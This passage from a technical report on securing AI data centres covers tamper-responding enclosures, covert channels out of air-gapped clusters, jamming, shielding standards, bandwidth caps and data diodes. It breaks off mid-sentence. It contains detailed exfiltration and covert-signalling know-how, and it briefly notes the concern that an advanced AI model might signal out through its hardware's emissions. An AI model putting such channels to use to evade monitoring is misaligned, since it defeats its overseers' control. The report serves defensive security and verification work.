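| One server | 4 | 17 months | 2,500 |
| One rack | 72 | 29 days | 139 |
| One scalable unit | 576 | 3.6 days | 18 |

These times are only a rough guide to how often technicians would have to open an enclosure, because a restart fixes some failures and the hardware can work around others.

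The last column matters most for large-scale hidden work. If each break-in carried an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery, a prover that opened 139 racks would face a 75 per cent chance of being caught. With enclosures around whole scalable units, the chance would be only 17 per cent. Practice on replicas could make the risks less independent. A thief who wants a model's weights might need to open only one rack, so the risk of discovery protects the weights much less.

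### Heat, repairs and false alarms

The small modules that protect cryptographic keys produce little heat compared with an AI accelerator. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, all of which has to cross the enclosure. A barrier between the chip and its cold plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the enclosure also contained the cold plate, the coolant pipes would have to pass through the wall and could give an attacker a way in.

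Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed coolant loop inside the enclosure, with a heat exchanger at the wall passing heat to a second loop outside. Air-cooled hardware needs openings, which a metal-coated foam could fill. Air would pass through, but a straight tool could not, and radio sensors could check whether anyone had changed the foam's shape. Neither idea comes with test results for an AI rack.

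If technicians have to open a rack every month for repairs, the prover gets regular chances to tamper, and the verifier has to supervise each repair or reseal the rack afterwards. Operators could instead install spare accelerators inside the enclosure and leave failed ones in place. This is easier in NVIDIA's racks, where switches connect the GPUs, than in a grid of Google's TPUs, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

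False alarms become more serious as the response becomes more destructive. *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* warns that a false trigger could erase keys worth millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. An AI company could usually load another copy of its weights after an accidental erasure. But a false alarm that destroyed every GPU in a rack could cost nearly $4 million, the price per rack that MIRI assumes. A saboteur who learned how to trigger the sensors could also destroy a cluster without getting inside an enclosure. Owners will therefore probably accept key erasure long before destruction.

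Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG parts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding an enclosure to existing hardware would be faster, especially if it fitted a standard server tray or rack, but someone could alter the hardware after it leaves the factory and before the enclosure goes on. The owner must also be willing to pay. Petrie and Aarne guess that an added burden of 1 or 2 per cent of the hardware's cost would be acceptable in normal circumstances, and about 5 per cent if regulation required it.

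### What has been tested on AI hardware

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes the clearest published test of a tamper response, though the test did not cover tamper detection. Licensed specialists made eight attempts to destroy NVIDIA P100 GPUs with small explosive charges, mostly commercial detonators that cost about $9 each.

The results were mixed, although the conference abstract calls the method effective. Four attempts destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, which might leave its stored secrets readable, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The arrangement closest to a finished product, with the detonator in a hole drilled through the heatsink, pulverised the chip in the one test reported. Nobody had connected the detonator to a tamper sensor. The P100 is also an old card. A data centre would need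 permits and safe containment before installing explosives near its technicians.

TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware, and Cankaya and colleagues list these enclosures among the proposed ways of verifying how accelerators are used. In a job advertisement for the company, jonathan h writes that the product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, and so protects both model weights and any governance features on the chip. The company was hiring engineers to design the sensor layers and conductive traces. The advertisement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is evidence of the company's aims but not of how well the product works.

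Nobody appears to have published an independent test of a complete tamper-responding enclosure around a working data-centre accelerator. A useful test would have to run for months at full power, with skilled attackers trying to get in.

### Could an enclosure resist a state?

Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They consider it an open question how much effort each additional device would take. If a state had to spend weeks on every accelerator, it might steal one model's weights but could not free 10,000 accelerators for secret training. If it needed weeks for the first accelerator but only minutes for each of the rest, the enclosures would offer little protection against weight theft or secret training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists tamper protection against well-resourced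 actors, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

Cankaya is more pessimistic, arguing in a working paper that full protection against a highly capable adversary, whose abilities the defender does not fully know, is unlikely in the near future "(if ever)". The paper accepts seals and PUFs as extra layers, but only in a building that cameras, sensors or guards watch continuously. The guards would come from diverse backgrounds so that neither side would have to rely entirely on the other's staff.

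An enclosure also cannot make the chips inside it trustworthy. Both sides would have to believe that the Guarantee Processor and the tamper sensors contained no hidden functions when they left the factory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip verification that concludes no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For example, an attacker might alter the chemical make-up of a few transistors without changing the visible layout of the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design and comparing random samples with it, or using processors from several manufacturers and taking a vote on their outputs.

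Tamper protection is appealing because it could keep hardware trustworthy in its owner's hands, and the need for guards removes some of that appeal. Enclosures can still help at a guarded site, because an intruder or a corrupt technician would need more time and would leave more evidence. The evidence so far does not support relying on unwatched enclosures for an agreement between rival states.

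## Hidden signals out of an air-gapped cluster and how to block them

A cluster with guards, sealed racks and no network connection can still send data out if something inside it acts as a transmitter. The transmitter might be a program that makes ordinary components emit a signal, or a device hidden in a server. A weaker signal can carry less data, so a defender who tolerates a small leak can calculate how weak the signals have to be.

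### How weak is weak enough?

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which any transmitter can reliably send data through a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power.

MIRI applies the formula to a radio band 1 gigahertz wide. To limit this band to 1 kilobit per second, log₂(1 + S/N) can be no more than 1,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 0.000001. Then

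S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.00000069

In decibels, this number is about −62, so the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The table gives the capacity of the same band at other signal-to-noise ratios.

| Signal relative to noise | Capacity of a 1-gigahertz band |
|---|---|
| 40 decibels above | 13.3 gigabits per second |
| Equal | 1 gigabit per second |
| 20 decibels below | 14 megabits per second |
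| 40 decibels below | 144 kilobits per second |
| 62 decibels below | 0.9 kilobits per second |

The first 40 decibels of protection cut the capacity only 13-fold, while the next 40 cut it almost 7,000-fold. Once the signal is well below the noise, capacity falls in proportion to signal power, so every further 10 decibels cuts it tenfold. A shield that has little effect on its own can therefore be very effective against a signal that is already weak.

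An attacker gains nothing by concentrating the same power in a narrower band. A narrower band contains less noise, but it also allows fewer pulses per second. In a 1-kilohertz band, the example signal could carry about 760 bits per second and would be much easier to detect.

### Software and planted devices

An operator worried about spies mainly has to guard against malicious software that uses the server's existing parts. A verifier also has to consider devices the prover has built for the purpose, which can be thousands of times faster. *BitJabber*, by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, compares its own covert channel with 14 earlier ones, and nearly all of these channels use a computer's existing parts. MIRI's survey adds experiments with purpose-built equipment. The table combines both sources, with rates in bits per second.

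| Medium | Fastest with a computer's own parts | Fastest with purpose-built devices | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300,000 | Depends on power and bandwidth | Steel enclosure, jamming |
| Magnetic field | 40 | 100, through 1 mm of aluminium | Distance |
| Light through air | 4,000 | Very high with a clear view | Opaque walls |
| Power cable | 1,000 | Several million | Filter, added noise |
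| Sound in air | 230 | 800,000 over 0.7 m | Metal panels, bends in air ducts |
| Sound in metal | – | 17 million through 63.5 mm of steel | Gaps between racks, vibration mounts |
| Sound in coolant | – | 4 million through layers of steel and water | Falling water |
| Voltage in coolant | – | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | Grounding |
| Vibration of optical fibre | – | About a million (estimate) | Converting light to electricity and back |
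| Heat | 0.002 | – | None needed |

The acoustic experiments through metal had favourable conditions, because the researchers pressed their devices onto clean, flat surfaces with a gel that conducts sound. A device hidden in a rack would probably send data more slowly, but a defender planning for a state attacker cannot count on that.

### Radio and magnetic fields

A computer's memory gives off a radio signal at its clock frequency, and the signal changes when a program uses the memory. Zhan and colleagues sent data this way from two desktop computers, using a program with ordinary user rights. With the antenna close to the computer, they reached 300 kilobits per second with fewer than 1 per cent of the bits wrong. From the next room, through 15 centimetres of concrete, they reached 100 kilobits per second with an error rate below 0.5 per cent. The signal was usable up to about 3 metres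 from a computer with a metal case, and beyond 8 metres when the case had a glass panel.

Yu, Fu and colleagues object that most work on radio signals from memory relied on ideal radio conditions and stationary equipment. Zhan and colleagues worked in an ordinary office with plenty of background noise, so the objection about stationary equipment fits their experiments better. Their desktops also had DDR3 memory, two generations older than the DDR5 in current servers. An AI rack would have many more memory chips active at once, and their signals might drown out the sender's signal, or strengthen it if one program controlled them all.

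Concrete hardly weakened the signal, but metal stops radio waves well. A wave loses about 9 decibels for every "skin depth" of metal it passes through. The skin depth is

δ = √(ρ / (π × f × μ))

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, μ its magnetic permeability and f the frequency. MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at about 7 micrometres for the 800-megahertz signal in Zhan and colleagues' tests. A sheet 1 millimetre thick is about 140 skin depths, so practically nothing gets through the steel itself.

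A shielded enclosure leaks at its doors, seams, vents and cable openings. A honeycomb of narrow metal tubes over a vent lets air in while weakening radio waves, because a wave fades quickly in a tube much narrower than half its wavelength, which is 1.5 centimetres at 10 gigahertz. Optical fibre can pass through a similar tube, but a metal wire would carry the signal through.

Shielding works worst at low frequencies, where the skin depth is larger. At 1 kilohertz the skin depth of copper is about 2 millimetres, so a 1-millimetre sheet absorbs only about 4 decibels. In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) used malware to make a computer emit signals below 60 kilohertz, which a phone or laptop with a $1 antenna could receive from 2 metres away or more. Other experiments have sent data magnetically through shielding, including one listed by MIRI that reached 40 bits per second over 1.5 metres through a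 Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting metal.

MIRI's design doesn't block magnetic signals, on the grounds that their low frequency limits their data rate. That is reasonable for the devices tested so far, but a low frequency doesn't guarantee a rate below the allowance of 5 kilobits per second discussed earlier. A 1-kilohertz band with a signal 20 decibels above the noise can carry 6.7 kilobits per second. A verifier would also have to make sure the magnetic signal was weak. The simplest way is to keep possible receivers several metres away, since magnetic fields fade quickly with distance.

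### Power cables

Electrical wiring carries data well, and household power-line modems send several megabits per second over it. A filter can block high frequencies while letting through the mains supply at 50 or 60 hertz. MIRI explains that the filter must pass frequencies up to at least ten times the mains frequency to avoid wasting a lot of power, and that commercial filters made to TEMPEST standards often pass signals in the kilohertz range.

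A 10-kilohertz band can carry 10 kilobits per second if the signal is as strong as the noise, and 67 kilobits per second if it is 20 decibels stronger. MIRI counts 64 power cables for a pod of eight racks, which is consistent with NVIDIA's design of eight power shelves per rack. If the attacker can use every cable independently, their combined capacity is between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second.

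The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a stricter rule for the power filters on its shielded rooms. Its *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994) requires them to weaken signals by at least 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. It also limits the voltage drop across a filter to 2 per cent. If that drop came entirely from resistance, it would waste up to 24 kilowatts in a 1.2-megawatt pod. These filters still leave the band below 1 kilohertz open, where 64 such cables could carry about 426 kilobits per second, or 85 times the allowance, if the signal were 20 decibels above the noise.

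The verifier can achieve the remaining reduction by adding random noise to each cable. For 64 cables to leak no more than 5 kilobits per second in total, each must stay below 78 bits per second. In a 10-kilohertz band, this requires the signal to be about 23 decibels below the noise. MIRI expects that cheap electronics can limit each cable to tens of bits per second.

That is plausible for a small hidden transmitter but doubtful for a signal the pod itself makes by varying its power use. If a program varies the current in one cable by 1 per cent, the added noise would have to vary it by about 14 per cent to bury the signal 23 decibels deep. On a cable that supplies 33 kilowatts, this would take equipment that can handle several kilowatts. Batteries or capacitors that smooth the pod's demand might be a better defence against such slow signals. The server's power supplies also smooth out rapid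 changes, which may be why the software attack in the table reached only 1,000 bits per second.

### Sound and voltage in metal and coolant

Airborne ultrasound is relatively easy to stop. Air and steel carry sound so differently that a steel surface reflects almost all the ultrasound that hits it. MIRI calculates a loss of 88 decibels through one metal panel, and another 15 to 25 decibels at each right-angle bend in a duct. Lower frequencies get through a thin sheet more easily because the whole sheet vibrates, but they carry less data. An ultrasonic transmitter has no legitimate purpose in an AI server and needs contact with the air, so an inspector has a good chance of noticing it.

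Sound travels much better through solid metal than through air. In one experiment in MIRI's survey, a signal carried 17 megabits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel. Racks that touch each other or stand on the same metal frame could therefore exchange data through vibration. The remedy is to leave a physical gap between the racks and put vibration-absorbing mounts under them.

These gaps also stop electrical signals from passing directly between racks or into the enclosure wall. Metal pipes and conduits need separate treatment. MIRI proposes grounding coolant pipes to the enclosure. For metal conduits that leave a TEMPEST enclosure, a building specification from NAVFAC, the US Navy's construction command, requires a non-metallic section at least 150 millimetres long, close to the outside of the shield.

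The coolant can carry both sound and voltage. MIRI considers a column of treated water 2 metres long and 1 square centimetre in cross-section, which has a resistance of about 20 million ohms and thermal noise of about 200 microvolts over a 100-kilohertz band. MIRI calculates that a 10-millivolt signal could carry about 1.5 megabits per second through the column, although Shannon's capacity formula gives 1.1 megabits per second for the same values.

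The true figure is probably much lower. Water in a pipe also acts as a capacitor, which suppresses rapid changes in voltage. A band of 100 kilohertz would require a capacitance of about 0.08 picofarads, which is very small for 2 metres of pipe. With 10 picofarads, the band would shrink to about 800 hertz and the channel's capacity to roughly 15 kilobits per second. This is still above the allowance, so the channel needs blocking even if the original estimate is far too high.

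MIRI proposes letting the cooling water fall through open air into a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure. The air gap breaks the continuous column of water that would otherwise carry sound, grounding the tank removes the voltage signal, and an inspector can see whether anyone has run a cable through the pipe. The closed coolant loop that Petrie and Aarne suggested for tamper-detecting enclosures would not stop sound this way, because sound can cross the metal wall of a heat exchanger.

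A falling column complicates a real cooling system. The water loses its pressure in the tank, so the operator needs pumps on both sides, and contact with air can contaminate coolant that must pass through very fine channels above the chips. Nobody appears to have tried it on a rack of AI accelerators.

An attacker might also avoid all these media by tunnelling under the building and drilling into a server from below. MIRI suggests putting a plate of tempered glass under each rack, since the glass would shatter if drilled.

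### Optical fibre

A dishonest sender could hide extra signals in the monitored fibre links by adding a second colour of light that the monitoring device does not detect, or by altering the light's polarisation or timing. Someone could also hide a separate fibre, less than a millimetre thick, inside almost any solid object.

A fibre can act as a microphone, and commercial systems detect vibrations along kilometres of fibre by measuring small changes in the light inside it. MIRI cites a product with a bandwidth of 50 kilohertz and infers a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 decibels from another experiment, in which the sound travelled through air. Those values give a capacity of about 415 kilobits per second. A transmitter touching the fibre would avoid about 30 decibels of loss and raise the capacity to about 900 kilobits per second.

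The main defence is optical-electrical-optical conversion. A device at the perimeter receives the light, turns it into electrical bits and uses its own laser to send those bits onward. This removes signals carried by extra colours or changes in polarisation. The device can also send the bits in batches or at random times to remove signals hidden in the timing, as Cankaya suggests. The conversion does not remove messages hidden in the bits themselves, so whoever records and checks the traffic has to look for those.

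The converter should be controlled by the party that distrusts the sender. The verifier controls it where the prover's data leave a pod, because the prover might be hiding signals in the data. Where the verifier's monitoring devices send reports out of the building, Cankaya gives the converter to the prover, because the prover fears that those devices are stealing secrets. A passive splitter then returns a copy of the outgoing light to the verifier's device, which can check that the prover has not altered the report.

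The price depends on how many fibres leave the pod. A pod that only runs finished models needs a handful of transceivers, the parts that convert between light and electricity, because little data has to cross its perimeter. A pod that trains a model together with other pods needs many more. NVIDIA's scalable unit has 576 GPUs with one fast link each, and converting each link takes two transceivers, one facing each way. At $500 each, the 1,152 transceivers would cost $576,000, or 1.8 per cent of the price of eight $4 million racks.

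Where conversion costs too much, MIRI suggests switching one sensitive detector at random among many fibres to check for unexpected light. The verifier would keep the detector's exact capabilities secret, as with its other sensors.

### Jamming and listening at the same time

Raising the noise lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, just as weakening the signal does. A jammer does this by broadcasting random noise that an attacker cannot predict and subtract. MIRI writes that the noise can be far stronger than a rack's normal emissions without harming the electronics. But it could also hide the attacker's signal from the verifier's sensors.

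MIRI proposes two ways to avoid this, both based on the military practice of "look-through". In continuous look-through, the jammer never stops, and the sensor subtracts the jammer's noise, which is known exactly. Researchers have removed 39 decibels of noise this way with ordinary radio equipment. In interrupted look-through, the jammer pauses briefly so that the sensor can listen. An attacker does not know when the pause will come, and any signal already on its way will reach the sensor before the attacker can react. This is easier with sound, which takes about 6 milliseconds to travel 2 metres, than with radio waves, which take about 7 billionths of a second.

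MIRI combines jamming and shielding in one formula:

S/N ≤ P(covert) × a / P(jamming)

P(covert) is the strongest signal an attacker could send undetected, and *a* is the fraction of its power that passes through the shield. This formula is correct when the jammer and the receiver are on the same side of the shield, so it applies to a message sent into the enclosure or between racks separated by a metal sheet.

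It is too optimistic for a message on its way out. In MIRI's layout the jammer is inside the enclosure, so the wall weakens the noise as much as it weakens the signal. For a receiver outside, the ratio is

S/N = P(covert) × a / (P(jamming) × a + P)

If the jamming is still strong outside the wall, *a* nearly cancels out and the wall adds almost no protection. If the wall reduces the jamming to well below the natural background noise, the jammer adds almost no protection. The defender therefore gets roughly the better of the two protections instead of their product. A second jammer outside the wall would solve this but would disturb other people's radio equipment. MIRI notes that keeping the jamming inside the enclosure may avoid legal problems.

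If the jammer has to provide all 62 decibels, the sensor has to detect any signal stronger than that. After the sensor subtracts 39 decibels of noise, such a signal is 23 decibels below the remaining noise, so the sensor would need to listen for some time to find it.

Detection also works better against a hidden radio, whose signal should not be there at all, than against the memory signals in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. Memory always emits something when it is working, so a sensor would have to distinguish a coded message from the pattern of an unusual but legitimate program. A sensor that often confused the two would cause frequent false alarms, whereas shielding doesn't require telling them apart.

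### The strict approach

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on shielding. They require a secure room with TEMPEST protection, including radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning, and ban wireless devices inside it. Systems that process the most sensitive models also need shielded racks. They specify 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so no more than one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out. One reason they give is that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying the hardware's emissions.

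The draft attributes the 100-decibel figure to NSA 94-106, but NSA's requirement of 100 decibels across that whole range applies to power filters. *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide from the shielded-door maker Krieger Specialty Products, gives lower requirements for walls at low frequencies. The table lists the wall requirements in decibels.

| Frequency | Magnetic field | Electric field | Radio waves |
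|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilohertz | 20 | 70 | – |
| 10 kilohertz | 56 | 100 | – |
| 100 kilohertz | 90 | 100 | – |
| 1 megahertz | 100 | 100 | – |
| 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz | – | – | 100 |

At 1 kilohertz, the draft's figure would require a rack to let out a magnetic field 10,000 times weaker than NSA 94-106 allows. This may be a summarizing error, since the draft also accepts equivalent specifications, but a manufacturer would need to know which figure applies. Thiergart and colleagues list the required attenuation as an open question and are considering a reduced specification.

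A secure room may not have good shielding. The SL5 draft bases its rooms on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's standard for rooms that hold secret material. According to *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine), such rooms often rely on their distance from the edge of the site and are not radio-tight by themselves. To meet NSA 94-106, a room needs shielding on all six sides, special doors, filters and treatment of every opening.

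Shielding also deteriorates. According to Krieger Specialty Products, new rooms typically provide over 50 decibels of shielding with metal foil, over 100 with bolted panels and over 120 with welded steel, but the shielding of all three types weakens with time, and alterations can ruin it. The 50-decibel foil room corresponds to an older and weaker TEMPEST specification. The NSA requires a room to maintain its performance for at least five years without major maintenance.

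The NSA also requires tests around the door frame, air ducts, filters and accessible joints, and the lowest reading counts as the result for the whole room. The tester should put the transmitter inside and the receiver outside if possible. A verifier could use the same test. MIRI suggests that inspectors switch on a jammer inside the enclosure and measure how much of its signal gets out.

Commercial shielded racks vary in performance. A 40-unit rack from ETS-Lindgren (2026) provides 80 decibels of shielding at 5 gigahertz but only 60 at 10 gigahertz. The company's modular enclosure provides over 80 decibels up to 10 gigahertz and can accommodate liquid cooling (ETS-Lindgren, *Red Edge Enclosure*, 2026). According to EP&T's *Enclosure boosts defense against EMI/RFI*, a rack from Equipto Electronics exceeds NSA 94-106, but the article is a product announcement and includes no measurements.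 None of these sources describes a test with an AI rack that draws about 150 kilowatts.

A rough calculation shows how much a shortfall in shielding matters. Suppose a hidden transmitter sends 1 milliwatt spread over a 1-gigahertz band around 1 gigahertz, and the only noise outside is thermal noise at room temperature, which is about 84 decibels below 1 milliwatt. To limit the data rate to 1 kilobit per second, the signal must lose about 146 decibels before it reaches the receiver. With simple antennas, this requires the receiver to be about 5 metres away if the enclosure provides 100 decibels of shielding, 45 metres if it provides 80, and 450 metres if it provides 60. Real surroundings are noisier, which shortens these distances, while a large directional antenna would lengthen them.

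### The cheaper approach and its price

MIRI's May 2026 design uses a weaker enclosure and compensates with other defences. MIRI considers 100 decibels of attenuation difficult to achieve around AI racks because so much air, power and fibre has to pass through the walls.

| | SL5 draft | MIRI's design |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop a state from stealing a model | Stop a prover from hiding work |
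| Shielding | A shielded room, with shielded racks for the most sensitive systems | Sheet metal on at least five sides of an eight-rack pod, and between racks |
| Strength | 100 decibels, though this may change | Enough, together with the other defences, to limit leaks to kilobits per second |
| Openings | Treated to preserve the shielding | Conduits with at least two right-angle bends |
| Added noise and sensors | Not part of the shielding requirement | Essential |

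Each approach suits its purpose, because a verifier can tolerate leaks large enough to give a thief an encryption key. The small room where the verifier's computers examine the prover's records would need the strict approach even under an agreement of this kind.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per pod, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the eight racks. The enclosure is a small part of this, as its 68 square metres of 1-millimetre-thick steel would cost only $310 to $445 before cutting and assembly. The power filters are probably the largest expense, perhaps followed by the radio jammers and sensors.

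The estimate is based on a three-week survey, and MIRI labels it a work in progress. It assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide, but manufacturers now make most such filters to order and largely by hand. Even if the whole budget were spent on power cables, it would allow only about $550 to $2,300 for each of the 64 cables, including the filter and the device that adds noise. The estimate is also too low for a training pod that needs optical conversion on every fast link, since the transceivers alone could cost several times the estimate's upper end.

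Guards and inspections would cost extra. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden transmitters could destroy $40 million worth of hardware each time. Cankaya's later working paper sets a looser target for the entire verification system, which includes these defences. The system should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a prototype of the combined design or a detailed independent criticism of it. Cankaya's working paper still describes large-scale retrofitting of such defences as "less established" than the standards for secure rooms. MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would build a prototype and attack it before trusting the design. If the parties had to act quickly, MIRI would first address radio signals from ordinary components and signals in power cables,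 because an attacker can use both without installing hidden hardware.

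## One-way links and bandwidth caps on the wired boundary

Shielding can block hidden signals, but a useful model needs an ordinary path for questions and answers, and that path could carry the weights out. An operator can make the outgoing link too slow for a large file, or build links that carry data only one way. Both methods still work if an attacker controls the computers inside, as long as no other cable crosses the boundary.

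### The SL5 draft's networks

The SL5 draft comes from a task force of AI companies' security staff, data centre operators, chip makers and others. On present trends, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI systems automate AI research, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. At that stage, much of the value of a company's models would come from internal research, so Thiergart and colleagues designed version 0.1 of the draft (March 2026) for models that the public cannot access.

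The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include offices and data centres in different cities, joined by encrypted lines. At each connection between sites, traffic passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

This network contains the Weight Enclaves, smaller networks for the computers that handle the protected weights. Companies train, run and study the models there, in the shielded racks described in the previous section. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Research experiments designed by a model run on confined machines elsewhere in the SL5 Network. A thief would therefore have to get the weights out of the enclave and then across the air gap.

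The draft also divides buildings into red and black zones. Any computer with a network path to protected information has to be in a red zone, which has double-door entrances and unbroken walls, floor and ceiling. At least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone is inside. A black zone has no such path, though it can be in the same building. Red zones cover the enclaves and any office where researchers read a model's answers.

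Data from outside first enters a separate staging area, where software screens it for attacks such as poisoned training examples. People review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### Choosing the cap

An attacker who controls a switch can change a speed limit in its settings. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require hardware to limit the data leaving each enclave. One simple way would be to use a link whose electronics cannot run faster than the limit.

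A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each is 8 trillion bits, which would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to send at 1 megabit per second. The table compares this time with the number of 1,000-word answers the same link could carry. The last row is NVIDIA's recommended minimum for connecting a scalable unit to its owner's other networks.

| Speed of the outgoing link | Time to send the model | Answers per day |
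|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 180,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1.8 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 18 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 180 million |
| 200 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 360 billion |

A cap of 1 megabit per second would let each of 5,000 employees receive 360 long answers a day, so people would hardly notice it. Software agents outside the enclave would reach the cap much sooner. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 tokens per second for each GPU, a scalable unit's combined output is 9.8 megabits per second, nearly ten times the cap.

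Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. One is to send only the model's final answers, without its reasoning. If the model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, the scalable unit's answers need only about 0.9 megabits per second, which just fits under the cap. A company could also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or send out a short plan for a weaker model outside to carry out.

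The method works only if the model is much larger than the output the company needs, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A video model with 10 billion parameters might serve ten viewers at 5 megabits per second each, and a link fast enough for that could carry the model out in 27 minutes. A public chatbot giving a billion 1,000-word answers a day would need about 560 megabits per second, enough to send the trillion-parameter model out in four hours. This may help explain why the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed so strongly about output limits.

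The draft leaves each organisation to set its own cap based on its model's size and the attackers it expects. The task force lists the right thresholds as an open question.

### What shortens the 93 days

A thief can take the model in an altered form. The next table assumes the thief can use the whole 1-megabit link.

| What the thief sends | Size in bits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter | 8 trillion | 93 days |
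| The same model at 4 bits per parameter | 4 trillion | 46 days |
| A smaller model with 100 billion parameters, at 4 bits each | 400 billion | 4.6 days |
| A million 1,000-word answers | 48 billion | 13 hours |
| An add-on of 100 million parameters for a public model, at 8 bits each | 800 million | 13 minutes |

Compressing a model to 4 bits per parameter usually reduces its accuracy somewhat, which a thief may accept. The smaller model is a more serious problem because companies often make one themselves to save money. If it is nearly as good as the large one, the operator should base the cap on the smaller size. Separate limits also add up, as with leaks from several pods, so ten enclaves holding the same model, each with a 1-megabit-per-second link, could together leak it in nine days.

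The thief could also train another model to imitate the answers, a technique called distillation. This requires only permission to ask questions, with no malicious software in the enclave. At full speed the link carries about 5 billion tokens a day, and the cap applies in the same way whether they go to a legitimate user or a thief. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original, especially on subjects the answers did not cover. In the SL5 design the answers stay on an air-gapped network, so an insider would still have to get them out. To guard against distillation, an operator needs to limit and monitor what each user asks.

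A thief who took over the whole link would stop the company's own work and attract attention. Taking only a tenth of it would stretch the 93 days to two and a half years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. Thiergart and colleagues also want operators to account for the bandwidth used and look for data hidden in ordinary traffic, but they treat the cap as the safeguard that remains if this monitoring fails. An outside verifier would need a recording of the traffic as well, because a cap limits how much data leaves but not what it contains.

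### Data diodes

A data diode is a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. In a typical optical design, the fibre has only a laser at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. Even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends cannot send data backwards through the link, because the receiving end has no light source.

A data diode that points into a cluster protects secrets because nothing can leave through it, although malicious software can still enter along with questions and datasets. A diode that points outwards protects the cluster from interference. For example, it can deliver temperature readings to outside staff without letting them send commands in. It does not protect secrets, because malicious software inside the cluster could send them out through it.

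Most network connections need traffic in both directions because the receiver acknowledges what has arrived and the sender resends anything that was lost. A diode blocks these acknowledgements, so the sender has to transmit extra data that lets the receiver repair errors, and it cannot confirm over the link that a file arrived.

An inward diode can run at full speed even when a cluster's outgoing link is capped, because it needs no acknowledgements. On an ordinary connection, the receiver might send a 64-byte acknowledgement for every 3,000 bytes that arrive, or 1 bit out for every 47 bits in. If the acknowledgements had to share a 1-megabit-per-second outgoing link, data could enter at no more than 47 megabits per second, and a terabyte of training data would take two days to load.

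A cluster that answers questions needs paths in both directions. *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture* (2024), a patent application, describes two diodes between a more secret and a less secret network, and a trusted component that passes data through them. A model could still leak through the outgoing diode, so the diode needs a bandwidth cap and checks like any other outgoing link. But it carries only what the cluster explicitly sends, which is easier to check than a mixture of answers, acknowledgements and other network traffic.

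### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 design for a secure inference data centre, the SL5 facility mentioned earlier, uses diodes. The design divides the facility into strictly separate partitions, which should keep an intruder in one from simply moving to the next. Data would pass between partitions under formally verified protocols, which are mathematically proved to meet their specification.

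Such a proof covers every case in the specification, not just those someone tested. But it doesn't cover effects the specification leaves out. For example, a program could send the right answers and still leak information through their timing. Proofs are easier for small systems, and RAND wants purpose-built components with as few features as possible, designed using one method from the first concept down to the circuits.

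In March, Comer (of RAND) and Young had presented similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They listed the steps a secure AI data centre performs and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few staff on site. The service would run intermittently, and its users would have to accept delays. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

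RAND admits that similar constraints make its own design unsuitable for many users, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency could probably wait for an analysis, but delays like those Comer and Young accept would be a problem in an emergency. Fixed software gives an intruder fewer chances to install anything, but it also slows repairs when someone finds a flaw. The design would not suit a company that changes its models and code every week.

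### The management network as a way around

A slow main link does not help if a faster cable also crosses the boundary. The most likely one belongs to the management network, which connects the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), small processors that let administrators control servers remotely. In NVIDIA's GB200 design, a scalable unit has 144 servers, and management ports run at 1 gigabit per second. A port that led outside could in principle transmit the trillion-parameter model in 2.2 hours. However, a BMC might not be able to send data that fast, and the attacker would first have to reach the weights through the server.

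NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own researchers got from a BMC to the server. They studied widely used firmware from American Megatrends, found 18 flaws and built nine working attacks. One route went as follows:

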